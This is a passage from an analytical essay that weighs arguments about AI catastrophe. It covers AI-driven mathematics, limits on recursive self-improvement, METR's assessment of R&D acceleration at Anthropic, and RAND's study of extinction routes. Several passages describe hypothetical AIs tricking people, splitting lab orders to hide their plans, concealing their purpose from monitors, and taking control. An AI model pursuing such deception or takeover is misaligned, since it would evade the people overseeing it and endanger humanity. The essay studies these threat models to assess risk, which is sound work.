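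- David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins that don't exist in nature. His laboratory now does much of this work with AI, although it still has to make and test the designs to see which ones work.

Most of this progress has been with biological materials, with which Smalley had accepted that precise chemistry was possible. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler out of diamond or anything else.

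The blogger titotal investigated the diamond version in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots: deadly threat or dead-end?* (2023). "Diamondoid bacteria" is Yudkowsky's name for the machines that kill everyone in his scenario. titotal found that a handful of people had done most of the research, mainly in computer simulations. The physicist Philip Moriarty had won a large British grant to try some of the proposed steps in a laboratory, but the project never got as far as building things from diamond. titotal concluded that the field had nearly come to a halt and that such machines were a very long way off, if possible at all.

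Defenders can reply that a few people's work on one large grant is weak evidence about what a much bigger effort could achieve. This is reasonable, but it only explains why the evidence is missing. Yudkowsky still needs a positive reason to think the machines would work.

Their better reply is that an AI could build such machines without diamond. Bacteria already copy themselves using ordinary proteins and the energy around them, so tiny self-copying machines are clearly possible. But machines of this kind are less frightening, because they would have to draw on much the same chemistry and energy as bacteria, which have been competing with one another and with our immune systems for a very long time. It isn't obvious what a new machine could do that hasn't already arisen through evolution.

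Evolution does miss things. No animal evolved a gun in hundreds of millions of years, and invasive species often thrive in places where they didn't evolve. But the gun is a less helpful comparison than it seems, because people made guns with forges, fuel and mines outside their own bodies, while a microscopic machine would have to carry everything it needed or find it nearby.

An AI that wanted to kill people might not need nanotechnology. It could try an engineered disease, as the AI in *AI 2027* does, which requires much less new science. But unlike Yudkowsky's machines, a disease couldn't also replace human industry. The nanotechnology example is therefore a poor guide to how soon an AI could do without us, even if some simpler weapon would work.

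### Mathematics, where thinking may be enough

An AI can check its answers in pure mathematics without physical experiments. Lean, the language in which Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, rejects any step that doesn't follow from the ones before. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that a model can propose thousands of flawed arguments, and people need only trust arguments that pass the check. Kelly said that an intelligence has to have failures before it gets results, but in mathematics an AI can go through those failures at the speed of a computer.

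AI has made very rapid progress under these conditions. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, no language model had resolved a fairly well-known open problem until May 2026, when one resolved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. By the end of November, AI companies and their staff had claimed solutions to several of the hardest problems in mathematics, though these claims had been checked to varying degrees.

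For about ninety years, nobody had been able to say whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, so that a smoothly moving fluid reaches infinite speed. OpenAI, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), announced on 8 September that one of its internal systems had proved that they can. It released both a written proof and a version in Lean. The result applies when an outside force pushes the fluid, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. (The official statement of the problem allows for such a force.)

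A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't match the written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still believes the code contains a correct solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger result, in which the equations break down with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had yet checked it. Their proof relies on a numerical certificate that they hadn't released at the time. OpenAI also says it can prove that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic particles, has a sound mathematical basis, but it has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examines it.

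The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, is in much better shape. Alpöge released his proof on the same day as the Navier–Stokes paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it a day later. They confirmed four things:

1. The version of the hypothesis in Lean's main library, Mathlib, is correct.
2. Alpöge's code compiles without errors.
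3. The code proves that version of the hypothesis and not some other statement.
4. Several independent checking programs accept the proof.

Two of those programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false argument, given the usual foundations of mathematics. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes separate checks that also found no errors. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that by 26 November Rubinstein had found none in Anthropic's shortened version either.

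People have taken longer to understand the proof than computers took to check it. Rubinstein's draft guide is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page account of the main ideas on 2 December. Around the same time, Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reported that nobody had documented a serious error but that no full, independent human review had taken place. The proof is almost certainly correct, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, hasn't yet recognised it. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the institute's rules require publication, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

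The result is evidence that AI can do more than repeat what people have written down. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) says that Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for less than six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. The question had been open since 1859. Alpöge chose the approach, so his expertise mattered, but he says that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end.

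Mathematicians have tacit knowledge too. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* explains that the mathematician Terence Tao calls the knowledge surrounding a proof its "penumbra". Someone who works on a problem for years learns which approaches fail and why, and this shapes how they write up the one that works. The Riemann proof arrived without most of that knowledge, which is partly why people find it so hard to read, but it is still correct. An AI may therefore be able to get results in a field without acquiring practical knowledge in the form that experts have it, provided that it can practise and check its own work.

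That condition seldom holds outside mathematics. Even a perfect proof about the Navier–Stokes equations would establish only facts about the equations. Real water can't move infinitely fast, so if the equations predict that it does, they no longer describe water, and only measurements could show what happens instead. Physicists already trust Yang–Mills theory, even without a proof, because its predictions match their data.

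Yudkowsky responded to Alpöge's announcement by calling the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Understanding AI considers this possible, but suggests that the intelligence needed for such a proof might not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. Both views fit what has happened so far. The proof is strong evidence that AI can carry out very long chains of reasoning when a computer can check each step. To design a new weapon or run a factory, an AI would need long chains of reasoning that a computer can't check so easily.

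### Ways round the laboratory

An AI that needed experiments could pay people to do them. Commercial laboratories already take orders from customers they have never met, and Yudkowsky and Karnofsky assume that an AI could hire or trick people into helping. This largely solves the problem of tacit knowledge, because experienced technicians already know how to do the work. But they might wonder what an unusual order was for. An AI could divide the job among several laboratories so that none of them saw the whole plan, though this would make it harder to find out why something had gone wrong.

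An AI could also run many experiments at once. In early 2026, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks and told it to find a cheaper way of producing proteins. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, and the cost of production fell by about 40 per cent. But GPT-5 had to wait for the results of each round before it could plan the next, and many experiments take much longer than these did.

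Sometimes an AI wouldn't need new experiments, because people have already collected the data. AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the shapes of proteins from roughly 170,000 shapes that biologists had worked out since the 1970s. Forecasters could rightly say that a clever enough AI found the answer in existing data, and Kelly could rightly reply that biologists took half a century to collect it. Whether an AI could do the same in another subject depends largely on whether a similar archive exists, and there is none for self-assembling nanomachines, since nobody has built any.

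Simulation can replace some experiments too. Engineers test aircraft designs on computers before building them, and they can trust the results because they have long compared simulated wings with real ones. Simulation works least well for things that differ most from anything people have measured, such as the most alarming technologies in the scenarios.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, offers a useful way of thinking about all this in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Economists ask how much extra output a business would get from one more worker or one more machine, and the answer depends on what else it has. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei suggests asking the same question about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more we would achieve at a given task if we were smarter and everything else stayed the same. He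 lists five things that can hold intelligence back:

- the speed of the outside world, including how fast cells grow and machines run
- a lack of data, as in particle physics
- systems that are too complex or chaotic to predict
- laws, habits and other constraints that people impose
- the laws of physics

Hanania has argued that the returns to intelligence diminish. Amodei's approach allows those returns to vary by field. Extra intelligence evidently achieves a great deal in mathematics, where the other ingredients are easy to obtain. It would achieve less in weather forecasting, because a tiny error in today's measurements grows into a large one within a couple of weeks.

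Amodei also thinks that slow experiments and bad data would limit AI at first, but that it would later find ways around many of these limits, for instance by inventing better instruments or replacing animal experiments with ones in a dish. He argues that clinical trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit, and that better drugs would need shorter trials. He expects powerful AI to make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years.

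This estimate depends on how much of the waiting AI could eliminate. If a century of biology takes ten years, unavoidable waiting can take up at most ten of the hundred years. Biologists can judge whether that is realistic for their own subject, but no one has measured how much waiting is unavoidable in biology as a whole.

Kelly and Amodei disagree less than their tone suggests. Both reject the idea that everything changes the day after a superintelligence appears, and both expect AI to speed up discovery. Kelly concluded that "you can relax", but Amodei's timetable would leave people only a few years to respond to changes that would otherwise have taken generations. The thinkism argument works well against forecasts of a catastrophe that takes days, but it is much weaker against forecasts of one that takes years.

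The need for experiments weakens the nanotechnology example in *AGI Ruin*, where the AI goes straight from design to working machines. But the AIs in *AI 2027* have years to work and help from governments. An AI in that position could run as many experiments as it liked, and people would welcome the results. So an AI that needs experiments could still cause a catastrophe, but it probably couldn't prepare one entirely in private. It would need either secret helpers or people who trusted it with laboratories and factories of its own.

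### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor think people will be slow to give that kind of trust. In *AI as Normal Technology* they distinguish inventing a method from turning it into products, and both from the much slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Electricity is their main example. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. It took them about forty years to give each machine its own motor and rearrange the building around the flow of work, which brought much larger gains.

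They also argue that much of the knowledge an AI needs will come only from use. Engineers spent two decades letting driverless cars travel a little further, collecting data on what went wrong, and improving them before the next step. Nobody could skip ahead, because the data from each stage came from cars that were already on the road. Where mistakes are dangerous, people have good reason to go slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis that American hospitals adopted and that turned out to miss two-thirds of cases. (What they would do about the risks of AI is a matter for a later section.)

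In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply published by the AI Futures Project, Alexander argues that AI is already spreading much faster than this. Doctors, lawyers and officials started asking chatbots for advice without waiting for their institutions to reorganise, and many patients ask a chatbot before they ask a doctor. He has a point, since a chatbot needs no new building and costs little to try. But the number of users shows how many people have tried AI, not how much they let it decide. A general who asks a chatbot to summarise a report hasn't given it control of any missiles, and the race ending of *AI 2027* requires something closer to handing over that control.

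Alexander replies to the driverless car example that driving itself doesn't require two decades of data, since a teenager can learn it in hours. The cars needed so much data because present AI learns far less from each example than people do. If someone builds an AI that learns as efficiently as a teenager, the slow cycle of use and correction will speed up enormously.

It is hard to say how much of the teenager's advantage comes from efficient learning. Motorcycle instructors notice that their pupils seem to know things nobody has told them. To turn right at speed, a rider first has to push the handlebars slightly to the left. Instructors can leave this out and just tell pupils to look where they want to go. The pupils then make the movement without being aware of it, and often don't believe afterwards that they did. This is an example of what Polanyi called tacit knowledge. Pupils may have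 acquired most of it before their first lesson, through evolution or years of walking, running and falling over. In that case, a new AI might have to go through its own version of those years.

It would only have to do so once, though. A company can copy what one AI has learned into a million others, whereas every teenager has to learn to drive separately. An AI that had learned to walk in a robot's body might also find driving easier to learn, as people seem to. The need for practical knowledge would then slow down the first machine to master a skill much more than later ones.

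Alexander's last argument is that AI will probably begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the result will be so capable that we can infer little about it from today's limits. If AI learns to do AI research, it can get better at learning from few examples before hospitals and factories adopt it, because AI companies will be its first users. Adoption could then be slow in most of the economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, without slowing progress in the AI industry, which matters most to the forecast.

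## Are there obstacles on the way to self-improving AI?

Alexander's last argument and most of the catastrophe scenarios depend on AI learning to do AI research. If recursive self-improvement stalls early, the AIs in those scenarios never gain the abilities that later events require. AI research has the advantage over biology and chemistry that its experiments run on computers, but it could still meet obstacles of its own.

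### How fast could the loop run?

Each turn of the loop is supposed to bring the next model sooner. That would leave people less and less time to check a model before it starts helping to build its successor, as Rodriguez warns in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

Whether the loop runs away or fizzles out depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. A simple equation captures this:

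dA/dt = cAᵏ

Here A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is how fast it grows, and c is a constant that covers everything else, such as the number of human researchers. The exponent k measures how strongly growth depends on the AI's existing capability. If k is 1, capability grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If k is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, which is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. If k is below 1, capability keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer.

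More exactly, each doubling takes 2¹⁻ᵏ times as long as the one before. Suppose that the first takes a year:

| k | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | 75 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3.3 years |
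| 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | just under 2 years |

When k is 2, the equation gives an infinite number of doublings in two years. That is impossible in reality, so k must eventually fall. But the forecast only requires k to stay above 1 long enough for AI to progress from today's models to a superintelligence.

The value of k also depends on how we measure capability. According to Naam, the time horizon has doubled with each rise of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So if time horizons double at regular intervals, k is 1 for time horizons but 0 for the index, which rises by the same number of points each year. The most useful measure here is how much research an AI can do in a month, because that research feeds back into improving AI.

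### What would push k down

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. This doesn't by itself prevent an explosion. Suppose an AI with twice the capability does twice as much research. Then k is below 1 only if the next doubling of capability is more than twice as hard as the last one. The critic therefore has to show that the problems get harder faster than the researchers get better.

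Limited computing power makes this much easier to show. Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests run on expensive chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If AI doubles the labour but the company buys no more chips, progress becomes only 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55). Doubling the speed of progress would take about 3.5 times as much labour. In the loop, acceleration now stops once each doubling is 1.46 times as hard as the last, rather than twice as hard. The exponents are assumptions, but any formula in which ideas need testing will give a similar result.

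Slow experiments have much the same effect. Training a large model takes weeks or months, no matter how quickly someone designed it. Researchers can try an idea on a small model first, but some ideas that work on small models fail on large ones.

Data could also run short, more so in some subjects than in others. Companies can generate huge numbers of coding and mathematics problems for a model to practise on, with a computer marking the answers. But nobody can automatically mark a decision about which research project to pursue, and it may take months to find out whether it was a good one.

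### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that adding processors speeds up only those parts of a program that can run side by side. The same reasoning applies to any process with a bottleneck. If f is the share of the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

A ten-week research project might involve eight weeks of coding and two weeks of deciding what to do and waiting for results. If AI makes the coding 12 times faster, the eight weeks shrink to about five days, but the other two weeks remain. The project then takes 2.67 weeks, which is 3.75 times faster. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take two weeks, so faster coding alone could never make it more than five times faster.

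This limit applies only while people do the same work in the same way. When a step takes less time, they usually do more of it. A researcher at Anthropic said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). If the extra ideas are any good, the gain is larger than the formula implies.

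It is hard to tell from Anthropic's own figures whether there are obstacles to self-improving AI. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Anthropic accepts in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in a note that coding agents must still have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, assuming that each line of code was as good as before (Kwa, 2026). Some of his colleagues disagreed. A reader of the note pointed out that if researchers spent half their time on other work, and needed a fixed amount of it for each piece of code, they could never produce more than twice as much code. Since the amount of code rose eightfold, either the other work is not such a strict bottleneck, or much of the new code is worth less than the old.

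### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Measuring how fast a company is progressing requires looking at its results as well as its code. The most thorough attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. The team didn't ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic refused a few requests for data.

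The main measurement was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Much of the evidence for a lasting change comes from unreleased models. thezvi points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that there was one sudden jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

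The interval makes the figure look more certain than it is. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the analysts' other choices. Different assumptions about how difficulty is spread across tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate dropped to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations, reported in Bot Mutiny, are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also progressed fairly slowly before late 2025, so part of its later speed may have come from catching up.

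After weighing all this alongside evidence it couldn't publish, most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. The acceleration surprised some of them. METR had reasoned that diminishing returns and the need for ever more computing power would make a large acceleration difficult, according to the German version of its report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

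METR also looked for obstacles ahead and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, which The Indian Express quotes in full, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. The conclusion also leaves room for an obstacle that would slow progress without preventing it. The result counts somewhat against the critics, since METR had exceptional access and still found no such obstacle, but it doesn't refute them, since METR could easily have misjudged one.

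Other researchers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. METR said the public would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

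Anthropic's public statement about how much AI was speeding up its research was more modest than its private one, although critics often suspect AI companies of exaggerating what their products can do. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

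### Twelve times faster at what?

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls on the messaging service Slack, where they voted with emoji on how much more productive the best internal model made them. The average in October was about 12 times, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated this as very weak evidence because, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's.

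Amdahl's law shows how both figures could be right. If AI made 55 per cent of the company's work 12 times faster and left the rest alone, the whole would go about twice as fast:

1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2

In that case Anthropic would gain little more from faster coding. Even if the same 55 per cent of the work took no time at all, the overall speedup would be only 2.2 times. To go much faster, the company would have to get AI to do more of the remaining work.

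People may also misjudge their own speed. In a trial that METR ran with early-2025 tools, software developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it was making them faster. AI has improved greatly since then, so the 19 per cent figure is out of date, but people may still misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

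In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt had already considered a smaller claim, that AI had made employees four times as productive. He took this to mean that AI was as useful as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. He thought this very unlikely, but said that if he came to believe it, he would expect powerful AI much sooner.

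### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

Anthropic could be going faster for ordinary reasons, such as having more money and staff. These would raise c in the growth equation but wouldn't be evidence about k. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. On that guess, if the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI. But this estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on a figure. One of them thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

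METR was confident that the computing power used to train models had not started growing faster. Tadepalli objects that companies also use computing power for research, to test ideas before the main training run. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, companies have a strong reason to buy more chips to test them. Once he accounts for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano likewise found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, according to Naam, though their analysis does not establish AI's share.

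This dispute is partly about how to assign credit. If a company buys more chips because AI has made its researchers more productive, we could credit the extra progress to the chips or to the AI. But the distinction matters for forecasts. If self-improvement works only when computing power grows along with it, it can't go faster than companies can pay for chips and manufacturers can make them. An AI that has just become much better at research would then have to wait for more chips, at least until it found ways to learn more from each experiment.

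### From benchmarks to real research

METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), has doubled every four months since 2024, or grown about eightfold a year. But it has a similar limitation to AECI, because a computer has to be able to mark most of the tasks, and companies can train their models on this kind of work. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that skills whose results are harder to check might not have improved as fast.

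In September, Ramez Naam asked where the "intelligence explosion" was. In November, he followed up with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses figures from inside Google and OpenAI. According to the paper, AI at Google succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real research tasks that take a person about nine minutes. The equivalent task length at OpenAI is 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted it upwards to allow for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Benchmark-based estimates of this task length are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

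Part of the gap comes from how METR times people. It uses the times of skilled newcomers, but an expert who already knows a project may finish a task up to ten times faster, so a task that counts as ten hours on the benchmark might take a company's own expert one hour. Naam argues that this doesn't explain the whole gap, and that real work is messier than any benchmark.

Forecasters can reply that exponential growth soon closes a large gap. Even a hundredfold gap would take fewer than seven doublings to close, or a little over two years at the recent pace. Starting from 16 minutes, AI would need about nine doublings to reach a working month, or roughly three years. Naam's more serious claim is that the real horizon isn't growing at that pace. He says that at OpenAI it grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would imply.

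The same company's data look better if we require less reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. An AI that fails half the time can still be very useful if someone can quickly see that it has failed and restart it, but it is much less useful if nobody notices the mistake. Without checking, a project of 20 steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, would succeed about 1 per cent of the time.

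The agents may also have improved more than these figures show, because researchers who trust their agents more will probably give them harder tasks of the same length. The agents succeeded in 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running finished models. OpenAI concludes that people remain central to its research.

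METR tried to measure less orderly work directly in its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one test, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's researchers considered none of their designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

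The first of these tests matters more for self-improvement, because inventing good evaluations is a normal part of AI research. Narayanan's co-author Kapoor was not surprised that the models failed. But a test that every model fails can't show how far they are from passing it, and models that scored close to zero on other hard tasks have sometimes done well on them a year or two later.

One predicted obstacle is a limit on how quickly companies can increase spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its makers reward success. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR revised its tasks in early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and attributed much of the acceleration to reinforcement learning. Companies could multiply their spending on it quickly while it was a small part of their budgets,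 but once it became a large part, it could grow only as fast as the budgets did. The post therefore expected the growth in time horizons to slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November results suggest that any such slowdown hasn't ended exponential growth on tasks that a computer can check.

### From a doubled pace to an explosion

Models already help make better AI by writing code, running experiments and letting researchers try more ideas, so critics can no longer say that nobody has shown how AI would contribute. Anthropic's progress has sped up at the same time. The evidence is weaker on how much AI contributes, and it doesn't establish that the loop will accelerate. If a company goes from one steady pace to another that is twice as fast, c in the growth equation is larger, but k could still be 1.

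A single doubling of Anthropic's pace is consistent with either a steady faster pace or continuing acceleration. If the pace stays at twice the old one, Anthropic will make two years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, every year. If every two years' worth of progress doubles the pace again, the next two years' worth will take a year, the following two will take six months, then three months, and so on, and the pace will grow without limit within two years. METR thinks there is a significant risk of further acceleration, and it saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

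Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But two years of data from one company are not enough to determine whether it will compound.

An explosion would also require AI to take over most of what people still do. Under Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if AI speeds up at least 90 per cent of the work. The 50-fold speed-up in *AI 2027* would require at least 98 per cent. At Anthropic, AI still mostly assists human researchers. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

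Progress could still become dangerously fast before AI can do all of the research. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of research into one, leaving people a tenth of the time to notice and correct their mistakes. To reach the even faster pace in *AI 2027*, AI would have to become good at choosing what to investigate and recognising which results matter. Forecasters expect these skills to improve along with the rest, but so far they have much less evidence for this than for the improvement in coding.

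## How much of a path to catastrophe has been worked out or observed?

However good AI becomes at research, it would still need some way to kill or disempower people. In 2025 three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, looked for one. They were sceptical about the danger, so the possibilities they couldn't dismiss deserve attention.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

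In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes the project he led. He, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are so adaptable, numerous and spread out. This hypothesis is close to the missing-path objection, except that one good scenario would refute the hypothesis. They asked whether an AI could kill us, not whether it would try, and they counted only the death of every human being as extinction.

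*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, examines nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate.

Nine countries have a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. That is too few to hit everyone directly, and too few to irradiate all the world's farmland, since each warhead would have to cover about 4,000 square kilometres. The smoke and ash would block some sunlight, but there would be less of both than after the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the RAND report's conclusions. The team considered a government that gives AI a part in launch decisions, an AI that tricks officials into a war, and an AI that takes over the weapons itself. They "could find no plausible way" for any of these to end in extinction, though any of them could kill an enormous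 number of people.

Disease was harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But his team thought someone could probably engineer diseases much deadlier than natural ones. The AI's main difficulty would then be reaching communities that had cut themselves off. The team couldn't tell whether this was a likely route to extinction, but they couldn't rule it out.

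The climate result was the most surprising. Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But factories can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of the team's hypothesis, but adds that it is unclear how AI would help cause it. The amount is less than the mass of plastic made each year, but plastic production takes many factories, and an AI would have to run an industry of that size while hiding its purpose from international monitors.

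The sceptics found one route that would physically work, but no convincing role for AI in it. They found another that might work, which would refute their hypothesis if it didn't include the word "conclusively".

### What the AI would need

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would fail to wipe us out unless it had all of the following:

1. the aim of causing human extinction
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
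3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
4. the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

The last requirement limits the order of events. An epidemic would kill the people who run power stations and data centres long before it reached the last isolated village, so the AI would need machines to replace those workers before it attacked, as in *AI 2027*. People would see it building the machines, even if they misunderstood the purpose.

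The first requirement seems to contradict the case for catastrophe. RAND found that none of its three routes could cause extinction by accident, whereas Soares expects us to die as a side effect of an AI's other projects. Both could be right, because RAND's three routes were all ways of attacking people. The team didn't examine a fourth route, in which an AI that covered the planet with its own factories might kill us without aiming to. An AI could also meet the first requirement while pursuing a quite different goal, if it decided to remove people because they were in its way.

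Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that met all four requirements, perhaps without intending to, so he says it is "not absurd" to think that AI could kill us all. He still opposes halting AI development, because people care about its benefits. He recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the most dangerous gases, watching for new epidemics and investing in AI safety research. Most of these measures would also make us safer from human attackers, so studying the routes was useful even though none of them led clearly from AI to extinction.

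### Taking control without killing everyone

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025) objected that a superintelligence would have no reason to limit itself to RAND's three routes. That is true, so RAND couldn't have shown that extinction is impossible. But saying that other routes may exist doesn't give us a reason to believe in any of them. One reader of the post complained that it lacked a concrete example.

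The Observatory's better objection is that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or one death for every 7,800 inhabitants. An AI could likewise take control without killing everyone, and it could then do anything to us, with no time limit.

The Dutch example leaves a lot out. By the time of the bombing, a German army had already fought its way into the country, more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers had died, and Germany was threatening to bomb Utrecht next. Afterwards the Germans governed largely through Dutch officials and police, until other armies defeated them five years later. An AI would likewise need its own forces or many people willing to carry out its orders, and it would have to stop anyone outside from coming to the rescue.

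Still, the Observatory is right that RAND set the bar very high. RAND's study doesn't address the possibility that humanity survives but permanently loses control.

### Losing control without an attack

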